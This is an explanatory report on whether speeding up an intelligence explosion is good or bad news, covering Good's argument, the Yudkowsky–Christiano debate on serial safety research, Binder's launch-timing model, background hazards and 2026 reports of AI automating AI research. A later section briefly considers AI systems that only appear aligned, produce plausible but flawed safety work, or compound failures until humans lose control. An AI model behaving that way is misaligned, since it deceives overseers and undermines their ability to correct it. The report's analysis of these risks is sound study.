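# Whether Speeding Up an Intelligence Explosion Is Good or Bad News

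## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence from AI systems improving AI systems. It is expected to produce superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who take this prospect seriously have long disagreed about whether to hope for it sooner or later. A later date gives researchers more time to learn how to make such a system safe. It also means more deaths from diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could wreck civilisation without a superintelligence there to help.

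### Good's argument

Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early thinking on the subject, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 expectation that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This loop, in which an AI system designs and builds its own more capable successor, is now called recursive self-improvement.

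Good treated the explosion as beyond question, but it depends on a premise about speed that he did not spell out. Suppose that each redesign brings an equal improvement, the first takes twelve months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The series 12 + 6 + 3 + … never reaches 24, so every generation arrives within two years, unless the machines first run short of chips or hit a physical limit. If the first step takes time t and each later step takes r times as long as the one before, the total time is t/(1 − r) when r is below 1. Progress is steady if r equals 1 and slows down if r is above 1, even though machines do all the designing. The ratio r tends to rise because ideas get harder to find, and to fall because each generation of machines amounts to a larger and better research staff.

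Nobody knows the value of r for AI research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper by Alan Chan and many co-authors from the AI policy research centre GovAI, leans cautiously towards an explosion. Only some thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and software that could do their jobs could run in parallel copies, adding the equivalent of millions more. According to the paper, preliminary evidence suggests that this could outweigh diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months or less. Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) takes the sceptical view. If the sceptics are right, AI may still become superintelligent, but over years in which people can see it coming.

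Good was unsure whether an intelligence explosion would benefit humanity. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He thought this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". To estimate its value, he started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He suggested a million times as much for the machine, a "megakeynes", but conceded that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but it might also make humanity redundant.

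### From docility to alignment

Good's condition that the machine be docile became a research subject. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the goal "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals and behaviour stay compatible with human interests even when it is very powerful. The usual word is now "aligned". *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes two early uses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked in 2014 for intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and shortly afterwards Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Nielsen also points out that a team that aligns its own system has done nothing about the systems its enemies build, a problem neither definition addresses.

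The original dilemma arises from that difficulty. A careful project is working on an aligned AI, but others may reach superintelligence first by a faster, less controlled path that relies on more computing power and less understanding. The careful project's safety window is the time left for safety work before someone can launch a system that could do irreversible harm. That window closes when the fastest capable rival is ready, however much work remains.

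The main concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. Launching superintelligence could cause such a catastrophe, but so could other events during a delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have an operation. Without surgery, the chance of dying on any given day is small, but it accumulates. This is a state risk, a danger that builds up for as long as one stays in a given condition. The operation carries a transition risk (Bostrom calls it "step risk"), which the patient runs once. For civilisation, the counterpart of the untreated disease is the background hazard, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes that superintelligence might remove. The analogy separates the two kinds of risk well but is a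 poor guide to who decides, because a patient can tell the surgeon to wait, whereas several companies and governments may each be able to launch superintelligence and expose everyone to the risk.

### Three meanings of acceleration

"Acceleration" can mean that superintelligence arrives earlier. It can also mean that improvement goes faster once it has begun, so that going from roughly human ability to superintelligence takes months instead of years. Or it can mean that builders switch to a quicker technical route, such as relying on brute computing power instead of waiting for better theory, or using whole brain emulation. A whole brain emulation is a working software copy of a particular human brain, made by scanning it in detail.

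Better computer hardware does several of these things at once, which is one reason people conflate them. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of chapter 14 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists the effects he discussed. More hardware makes machine intelligence arrive sooner, which is probably bad. It lets builders succeed with less understanding of what they are building, which is probably dangerous. It also tends to increase the hardware overhang, the computing power already in place that lets AI advance abruptly once someone finds the missing software. A larger overhang means a faster explosion, which Bostrom thought had both good and bad effects. People would have less opportunity to respond during the transition, and small projects, which he expected to be less careful, would have a better chance of succeeding. But one actor would also be more likely to end up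 in charge, without rivals to fight, which he counted as a benefit.

The same change can also speed up an intelligence explosion in one sense and slow it down in another. A treaty that stopped research on AI software but left the chip factories running would delay superintelligence. But if somebody found the missing software after decades of chip production, they could run it on all the accumulated chips, and the explosion would be more violent than it would have been without the treaty. A commenter described the reverse case in a 2013 LessWrong discussion of economic growth and AI. If Charles Babbage had completed his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, the commenter argued, programming would have started much sooner, and so would work on Friendly AI, with no hardware overhang to worry about. AI might then have arrived earlier, but with people better prepared for it.

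Whether "speeding up AI" is dangerous depends on which period gets shorter, because a month of research is more useful in some periods than in others. Shortening the long approach to the explosion by a month takes away a month of work with weak precursors of the system that matters, while shortening the explosion itself by a month may take away time when researchers could test their ideas directly on something very close to that system.

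### Good news and good policy

A fact is good news if learning it leads one to expect a better future. A policy is good if carrying it out leads to a better future than not doing so, counting its drawbacks, side effects and other people's reactions. The two judgements often agree, but they can differ.

Suppose convincing evidence emerges that superintelligence is three years away, when most people had expected thirty. For someone who thinks safety research is far behind, this is bad news even if every available way of slowing down would fail, for example because work stopped in one country would resume in another. It is also bad news if slowing down would make matters worse. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and a reader could accept this warning and still wish that superintelligence would arrive later.

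The opposite mismatch appears in the post that set off the LessWrong discussion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that slow growth is good news for Friendly AI (FAI). He did not conclude that anyone should try to cause a slump, writing that such an effort would probably have a very small effect and that many ways of trying it are risky. He asked only whether a decent person should take or avoid chances to promote growth that happen to come up. One reader suspected status quo bias and asked whether, if growth were already two points higher, the same person ought to seize opportunities to reduce it. Another pointed out that with billions of people in absolute poverty, low growth is politically destabilising, and that the world already has the weapons to destroy itself without AI. Both replies challenge slow growth as a goal, and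 the second, if right, is also a reason to doubt that slow growth is good news.

Another reason to keep the two apart is that news is evidence about the world, while one's own interventions may not be. If superintelligence turns out to be possible soon on ordinary computers, then it was easier to build than most people thought, and many groups may be able to build it. A government that spends a fortune to bring the date forward does not make superintelligence easy to build. So worlds in which AI comes early because it was easy to build may differ a good deal from worlds in which someone sped it up, and a verdict on the first kind does not carry over to the second.

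In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argues that the risk of catastrophe from AI depends heavily on how people build the technology and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, "AI is near" is partly a prediction about what people will do, and how bad the news is depends on how people respond to it.

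### What comes first

Much of the early thinking about policy assumed that superintelligence would come sooner or later whatever anyone did. Bostrom's general version of this assumption is the technological completion conjecture. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological effort does not cease. If research stopped permanently, the conjecture could still be true even though the technology never arrived. The conjecture also sets no limit on how long a capability takes to develop, even when people already have what they need to develop it. Suitcases with wheels, for example, became common only in the later twentieth century, thousands of years after people had both wheels and luggage.

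If most technologies do get built eventually, the thing to influence is the order in which they arrive. Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of speeding or slowing everything. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, mostly using examples of defences that ought to be ready before the corresponding weapons, such as vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ahead of new biological agents. A 2019 restatement gave special weight to technologies that raise or lower existential risk.

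Nielsen finds the idea attractive but hard to apply. He thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans because they can be evaded. House locks are worth having even though they do not stop a determined burglar, and public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to pursue. His larger complaint is that informed people cannot agree on which technologies are protective. A country with a missile shield, for example, may feel freer to strike first, even though the shield looks purely defensive.

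Superintelligence is the hardest case for the principle. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom listed it among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, whereas having it early would reduce other risks, above all the risk from self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen doubts that many people today would class work on superintelligence as protective, and he notes that it would make the nanotechnology problem worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Using the principle to decide whether to hurry therefore requires first settling whether superintelligence is mainly protective or mainly dangerous.

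### The question from 2011 to 2026

In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on LessWrong, asked a strategic question about which direction people should nudge the future in to improve the chances of a good outcome. Dai assumed that humanity would sooner or later want at least one Friendly superintelligence, because otherwise an unfriendly one would eventually appear or civilisation would collapse. But Dai doubted that humans were competent enough to build a safe one, since they seem at best just clever enough to build any superintelligence, and it would be surprising if making it safe took no extra cleverness. Dai therefore leaned towards delaying AI until more capable researchers, perhaps enhanced ones, could take over the work.

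Yudkowsky's 2013 post moved the argument from research strategy to the whole economy. He had grown up believing that economic growth was a very large part of human welfare, and he still thought this was an excellent first approximation for a world of steady technological progress. But if the outcome depends on "a race between Friendly AI and unFriendly AI", growth shortens the race, and he expected this to favour unFriendly AI because safety research depends more on steps that people must take in sequence.

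In a chapter of his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that the answer depends on whose interests count. On the impersonal view, which also counts the good of everyone who might come to exist, he judged faster hardware progress to be bad on balance. On the person-affecting view, which here counts only people who already exist, speed looks better, because most of them will be dead within a century and advanced technology might save them. In his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he applies the second view and models how long existing people should want to wait; the answer is often not very long. The paper is closer to a full development of a point already in the book than to the change of heart some readers took it for. In a note to the forum version, Bostrom explains that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but dropped it for length, and that judging the best timeline all things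 considered would require other factors too.

In December 2026 the question has a practical importance that it lacked in any of those years. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, and OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take staff days. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry and that companies must slow down. By November the Future of Life Institute, in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), was accusing his own company, Anthropic, of racing towards it. Connor Martin (2026), in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, warns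 that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Chan and his co-authors want governments to develop measures that include a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. To set one, an official would have to decide how many months of delay a given gain in safety is worth, and to whom.

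## How a faster path takes time from safety work

A month of delay helps safety only if safety researchers gain more from it than the people building more capable systems do. If a slowdown holds both groups back equally, they finish in the same order, only later. The best-known argument that general acceleration is harmful, from Yudkowsky's 2013 post on economic growth, therefore depends on a difference between the two kinds of work. The comments on the post contain many of the objections people still raise.

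### Insights that come one at a time

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky named serial depth as the most likely reason Friendly AI might lose its race with unfriendly AI. Serial depth is the length of a chain of discoveries in which each depends on the one before. A self-improving system will rewrite itself many times, and its designers need a theory of how its goals survive the rewriting. Yudkowsky expected that theory to require a long series of mathematical insights. Extra staff help only a little with such work, because mathematicians who need one theorem to see which to try next must all wait for it.

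Yudkowsky thought that unsafe AI depends less on a long chain of insights than safe AI does. A team that does not insist on understanding its system can try many designs at once, combine the pieces that work and make up for missing theory with computing power. Economic growth provides more researchers and cheaper chips, which help greatly with this kind of work but do much less to shorten a chain of insights. Growth therefore speeds up unsafe AI more than it speeds up safety theory. Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather the deadline fell in 2055 than in 2035.

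He agreed that a richer world also funds more safety research, produces more geniuses and may find ways to enhance human intelligence sooner. But he argued that the rest of the AI field gets the same money and geniuses, and can make better use of them. To avoid a debate about whether poverty makes a society wise, he asked a narrower question: if the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, would Friendly AI research be in a slightly better or slightly worse position? He admitted that this was a subtle question.

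One commenter doubted that keeping an AI's goals stable was the main obstacle. The commenter thought it would be harder to give the AI the right goals, because that problem is more philosophical than technical and humanity has far less philosophical talent to draw on. The commenter also suggested that the first AI might not need to rewrite itself endlessly. It could design a successor, pass on its values, and repeat this only a few times. That would avoid one long chain of mathematics, but the philosophical problem would remain, and it may be just as hard to speed up.

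### How speed can change the finishing order

An example made up for this report, including its numbers, shows how the mechanism works. Suppose that building superintelligence takes 20 years of work that extra resources can speed up. Making it safe takes 6 years of such work, plus 12 years that nothing can speed up. At normal speed, the safety work is finished after 18 years, 2 years before superintelligence is built.

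If everything that responds to resources goes twice as fast, capability work takes 10 years. Safety work takes 3 years plus the fixed 12, or 15 in total, so it finishes 5 years too late. This happens even though nobody has cut the safety budget and safety researchers get their answers 3 years sooner, because capability work finishes 10 years sooner.

The result is different if all 18 years of safety work speed up as easily as capability work does. Doubling the speed then cuts safety work to 9 years and capability work to 10. Safety work finishes first at any speed, because the speedup divides both totals by the same number.

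| Speed of work | Capability ready after | Safety ready after, with 12 fixed years | Safety ready after, with no fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 years | 24 years | 36 years |
| Normal | 20 years | 18 years | 18 years |
| Double | 10 years | 15 years | 9 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 12.6 years | 1.8 years |

Even in the last column, the lead shrinks from 2 years at normal speed to about ten weeks at tenfold speed. The shorter lead could matter if companies need time to adopt a safety method after someone finds it.

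If s is the speed, safety with its 12 fixed years finishes first when 6/s + 12 is less than 20/s, which is true while s is below about 1.17. Speeding up by about 17% therefore eliminates safety's lead. But slowing down does not always help. If safety needed 25 years of ordinary work instead of 6, it would finish second at every speed, and it would need a larger share of the people and money to finish first.

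Capability work may have fixed years too, since chip factories and power stations take a long time to build. If it took 6 years of ordinary work and 14 fixed years, safety would stay 2 years ahead however much the ordinary work sped up. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if safety research is more serial than capability work, not just partly serial.

### How likely the premises are

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later led alignment research at OpenAI, thought the whole argument improbable. In the same discussion he broke it into five claims:

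1. Future welfare depends above all on whether the first powerful AI is friendly.
2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant AI work has already begun.
3. The outcome turns mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
4. What makes that theory harder to get than unfriendly AI is mainly its serial depth.
5. One extra percent of economic activity this year noticeably changes how parallel the relevant AI work is.

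Christiano gave each of these at most even odds, and all five together under 1%. Even if all five were true, he guessed, one year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying that by a 1% chance gives an expected loss of 0.00002%, so small that almost any other effect of growth, such as a lower risk of war, would outweigh it.

Yudkowsky replied with his own odds, giving the first claim between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1. He dismissed the second as irrelevant, saying that even 80 years would not make him relax. He treated the third and fourth as one claim, that Friendly AI involves problems that depend heavily on insight and are harder to divide among many people than the cobbled-together designs that might be enough for unfriendly AI. He gave this combined claim between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 and called it the main weak point. He put the fifth at 10 to 1 or better, reasoning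 that a wealthier planet will have more AI researchers.

As percentages, these are 83 to 91%, 67 to 80%, and at least 91%. Yudkowsky did not multiply them, but their product is roughly 50 to 65% if the last odds are exactly 10 to 1. That is at least fifty times Christiano's figure. Yudkowsky blamed the method for the gap, arguing that a critic can make any event look improbable by listing enough steps and leaving out other ways it could happen. He said someone could have used the same method before 1969 to argue that nobody would land on the Moon. Christiano answered that most events that happen were unlikely beforehand, as any winning lottery number is.

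Yudkowsky and Christiano were partly answering different questions, Yudkowsky about the direction of the effect and Christiano about its size. To establish the direction, it is enough that safety is more likely to be the more serial field than the less serial one. Christiano granted that even a tiny effect would decide the matter if growth did nothing else. His doubts are strongest against the claim about ordinary economic growth, which influences AI through many other things. They are weaker against a direct acceleration of AI research, because the relevant work has now clearly begun and a company that doubles the speed of its own AI research affects AI directly. The third and fourth claims are as open as they were in 2013.

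### Whether growth really leaves less time to think

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth has the opposite effect from the one he claimed. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do, and remember, work that would otherwise have taken several people, each starting from scratch, so research becomes less parallel. In her example, driverless cars give researchers back hours they used to spend in traffic. On this view, growth is like slowing time down, and it seems like speeding time up only to people who notice that others work faster but forget that they do too.

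Grace is right that the amount of thinking done in a calendar year can vary. In the example above, some of the 12 fixed years would turn into ordinary work, and how much depends on what the researchers are waiting for. Better tools can remove paperwork, but they may do little to shorten the weeks a researcher has to spend confused before understanding an idea. Her argument also doesn't address half of Yudkowsky's, because growth still increases computing power, and he expected unsafe AI to benefit more from that.

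Another commenter pointed out that science already has ways to divide up serial work. Peer review lets mathematicians build on results they did not prove themselves, and whole new areas of mathematics have opened up quickly. Extra people would then be only slightly less useful in safety than elsewhere, and the important question would be which field grows more as society gets richer. The commenter guessed that safety might, because it brings little short-term profit and is therefore a kind of luxury, and richer societies spend a larger share of their wealth on luxuries. The commenter also suspected Yudkowsky of imagining that the few people then working on the problem would do much of the safety work that would ever be done. If thousands more were going to join, the rate at which they joined would matter more than how many years the first few had.

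Christiano made a broader case for growth, arguing that speeding up everything equally would change nothing, so the effect depends on what doesn't speed up. Ageing doesn't, and wars and accidents speed up less than the economy does, while most things that people do on purpose speed up fully. Growth should therefore be good on balance as long as people are mostly trying to do good things. He added that better education and public argument would make someone choosing between running a dangerous AI and waiting more likely to wait. Yudkowsky asked how faster growth would lead to that better choice. He argued that the decision comes at a certain level of scientific development, which a fast-growing world reaches with fewer years of serial thought behind it. Christiano compared this to telling dam builders that hiring more people would leave them understanding the dam less, because somebody might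 stumble on a crude way to build it first.

The dam comparison fits AI imperfectly because a dam usually has one builder, who can refuse to pour concrete until the engineers are satisfied. The people who stumble on the crude method in AI may work for a different developer from the one willing to wait.

One commenter in the thread argued against growth without relying on the serial premise. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, while the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 unit a year on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, only 100 of the 2,000 units of Friendly AI work are done by then, but growth removes about 65 years in which people might have noticed the imbalance and corrected it. Growth may raise the chance of a correction in any given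 year, but the commenter doubted that it would do so enough to make up for the lost years.

One reply to this calculation was that the people most likely to make the correction belonged to a movement that was growing faster than the economy. If so, time is especially valuable, because each later year has more of them. Another commenter thought this was perhaps the best single argument against growth, but noted that it depends on how much the movement's growth speeds up when the economy's does. If both speed up by the same proportion, faster economic growth does no harm in this respect. The commenter expected the movement's growth to speed up somewhat, though probably less than one for one, and knew of no way to measure the effect.

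### AI as the safety researcher

This argument assumes that people do the safety research. If AI systems can do it, the same progress that shortens the deadline also supplies more researchers, and AI systems working around the clock might do the work that was assumed to take a fixed 12 years.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic's in-house Anthropic Institute, describes an early trial in which the company gave a group of AI agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran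 experiments and shared their findings in parallel, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

That is a striking result against Yudkowsky's premise, since the agents found a way to divide a research problem among many workers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Calculating the score also requires somebody to know the correct answers, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap is left when the stronger system knows things that no human can check.

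For AI to help safety work keep ahead of capability work, AI researchers have to become good enough while they are still safe enough to trust, and the people in charge have to use computing power for safety that could have gone to building the next model. Since the same agents can do both kinds of work, their arrival does not by itself favour safety, and it may even favour capability. Agents do best when success can be measured, as it can in much capability work, for example by training time or a benchmark score. It is much harder to measure whether a model has understood what people want or only learned to look as though it has. If this holds, Yudkowsky's asymmetry would return in a new form, with capability work gaining more because it is easier to measure rather than because it is easier to do in parallel.

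The hardest condition to meet is that somebody must be able to tell whether the research is right. A system with slightly wrong goals could produce safety work that looks sound but leaves those goals uncorrected. Anthropic can imagine models aligned enough to find solutions people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they cannot find any. It can also imagine today's rare failures compounding as models build their successors, until people lose control. It concedes that people may lack the tools to know which is happening.

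Using the same invented numbers, suppose AI converts most of the 12 fixed years into ordinary work, and only r years stay at human speed because people have to read the results, argue about them and decide whether to rely on them. At speed s, safety work then takes (18 − r)/s + r years, and it finishes before capability work only if r is less than 2/(s − 1). That leaves people just under 2 years at double speed and less than three months at tenfold speed. As AI gets faster, people therefore have to hand over more of the judging to finish safety work first, which removes their protection if the AI turns out to be untrustworthy.

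### How much AI now speeds up AI research

In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues found that people observing the same laboratories disagreed about the growing use of AI in research. Some took it as a sign that full automation was on its way, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. AI companies have published many more figures since then, but most concern the speed of capability work. Hardly any compare it with the speed of safety work, although the relative speed of the two determines which finishes first.

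Anthropic has given the most detail. By May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its value. In a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and cites research by the testing organisation METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

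Output per engineer can also rise much faster than the speed of research. Suppose that writing code takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 56% as long, so it is less than twice as fast overall. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

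Two of Anthropic's tests come closer to research. In one, the company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. However, the goal is fixed in advance. The size of the speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result is no reason to expect real training runs to become 52 times as fast.

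The other test measured judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic's models can therefore often improve on a researcher's bad decision, but they are a long way from being able to set the direction of research themselves. Both results call for some caution because the judge was also a Claude model.

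*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the reaction to Anthropic's report, quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the report.

Four months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development, although AI had begun to automate some components of it with humans still involved.

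A finding about the whole process is better evidence about timing than a count of code, because faster coding brings the next model closer only if the rest of the work keeps up. But such a finding does not show what would have happened without AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, even an unchanged pace might already depend on substantial help from AI.

On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, appeared to say something different. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu credited the method with the models' better quality and faster release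 schedule, but did not claim that the process runs on its own.

The remark and the October finding are compatible if "recursive self-improvement" here means AI that helps researchers design, train and debug the next model, a looser meaning than AI that builds its own successor. Or things may have changed in those weeks. The interview is not enough to tell which, because Kavukcuoglu didn't estimate how much slower the work would have gone without AI, and a company can release models more often without making faster progress.

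## How a faster path shortens exposure to other dangers

A delay gives safety researchers time to lower the transition risk of launching superintelligence, but state risk keeps building up. A hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a century, and one of 1% a year adds up to 63%. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes that there is no general presumption for or against delay for transition risk. Postponing the launch by a year makes it safer only if people use the year well.

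State risk, which accumulates each year the world remains vulnerable, is a safety reason to speed up. An aligned superintelligence might detect new pathogens early or help hostile governments check that they are keeping their promises. If it ended all such dangers, reaching it a year sooner would remove a year of state risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, reaching it ten years sooner would avoid about a 1% chance of catastrophe. Speeding up would then be worthwhile only if it added less than about one percentage point to the risk from the superintelligence itself.

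A faster path shortens exposure only to dangers that superintelligence can remove. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns against leaving every problem to superintelligence, because some problems will arise before it can help and work on some solutions has to start well in advance.

Some of the other dangers are also transitions, so the order in which humanity faces them and AI matters. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about 1 in 10. His figures for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers still to come add up to about 8%. If humanity faces those dangers before AI, its chance of surviving both is 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83%. If an aligned superintelligence comes first and deals with everything else, the chance is 90%. But if rushing to build superintelligence first raises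 the AI risk from 10% to 17%, that gain disappears. Slowing down dangerous biology would also put superintelligence first, without taking any time from AI safety.

### Binder's rule for when to launch

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Damon Binder assumes that people can launch a superintelligence whenever they choose. If it is aligned, humanity is safe for good, and if not, humanity dies out. Until the launch, humanity faces a yearly background hazard h. The only goal is to maximise the chance of ending up safe, so deaths from ordinary causes during the wait do not count. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI when nobody knows how productive safety work will be, cites Binder's paper.

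Let p be the chance that a launch now would end in extinction. Waiting a little longer risks a background catastrophe, at a rate of h a year. Such a catastrophe destroys only what a launch would have achieved, which is a good outcome with probability 1 − p, so waiting costs h(1 − p) a year. Meanwhile safety work reduces p at a continuous rate r, which gains rp a year. At first the gain is usually larger. As p falls, the gain shrinks and the cost grows, until they are equal:

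rp = h(1 − p), which gives p = h/(h + r).

People should launch when AI risk has fallen to that level. If the risk starts at p₀, the wait is ln(p₀(h + r)/h)/r years. If p₀ is already below that level, they should launch at once.

Suppose AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level every year, to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The continuous rate r is about 0.105. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.9%, and AI risk takes about 38 years to fall that far. With a hazard of 1% a year, the threshold is 8.7%, and AI risk reaches it in about 17 years.

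| Background hazard per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of ending up safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% |
| 5% | 32% | 4 years | 55% |
| 10.5% or more | 50% | none | 50% |

Over most of this range, a tenfold increase in h shortens the wait by a little over 20 years. Overestimating or underestimating h lowers the chance of ending up safe. If people wait 17 years because they believe the hazard is 1%, but it is really 0.1%, their chance of ending up safe is 90% instead of 95%. If they wait 38 years because they believe the hazard is 0.1%, but it is really 1%, their chance is 68% instead of 77%.

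The value of h matters more when safety work is slow. If AI risk halved every year, the best wait would be about 8 years with a hazard of 0.1% and 5 years with a hazard of 1%, so a tenfold difference in h would change the date by only about three years. If AI risk fell by just 1% each year, the best wait would be 170 years with the lower hazard and about three months with the higher one, because a longer wait under the higher hazard would add more risk from other dangers than it removed from AI.

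The best waiting time also depends on the shape of the decline in AI risk. Binder's curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. If the risk instead fell from 50% by one percentage point a year until it reached zero, people should wait the full 50 years at any hazard up to 1%, but launch immediately at 2%. Nobody has measured which curve is closer to the truth, so the waiting times in the table are only illustrative.

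Binder also noticed that a government may use a different h from the one that applies to humanity as a whole. Suppose its leaders put the chance of their own country's destruction at 1% a year, while the hazard to humanity is 0.1% a year. They would launch once AI risk fell to 8.7%, although humanity would do better to wait until it reached 0.9%. Publishing a safety method that cuts AI risk from 12% to 8% could therefore make the world more dangerous, because such a government could then decide to launch.

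### What the background hazard might be

Natural dangers contribute almost nothing to the background hazard. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the record of past catastrophes and on how long other mammal species survive. If that were the only background hazard, the best wait in the example above would be at least a century.

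They put today's hazard of man-made catastrophe at about 0.1% a year, a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. Commenters on Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 post presenting an early version of the research, guessed lower. One started from Ord's estimate of a 19% risk from all man-made causes over a century, removed AI and unforeseen dangers, lowered the figure for engineered pandemics, and arrived at 0.3% to 4% a century for a world in which growth had stopped. Spread evenly over the years, that range gives waits of roughly 71 to 46 years. Another suggested that today's hazard might be 1% a century, mostly from existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate, with current research contributing perhaps a fifth.

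History is weak evidence about how large the annual risk is. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years. The chance of surviving that long is 45% if the risk is 1% a year and 92% if it is 0.1%, so our survival favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Even that ratio may overstate the evidence, since nobody would be around to record the other outcome.

Much of the disagreement is also about which dangers to include. Existing arsenals pose a state risk, which is small on the figures above. Most of the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates comes from technologies that don't exist yet, so its timing depends on how fast people develop them. Someone who expects cheap engineered pathogens within ten years should use a higher h for the years after that, which is a reason to want a safe superintelligence by then. That reason is weaker if they expect governments to control the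 pathogens.

### The Great Filter

*Superintelligence 27* summarises comments by Kenzi Amodei, who argued that the dangers before AI may be much larger than they look. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation. Between the birth of a star and a civilisation that visibly spreads through space, there must be at least one step, called the Great Filter, that almost nothing gets past. Humanity is already past it if the hard step was the origin of life, but if it is still ahead, humanity will probably fail at it as others did.

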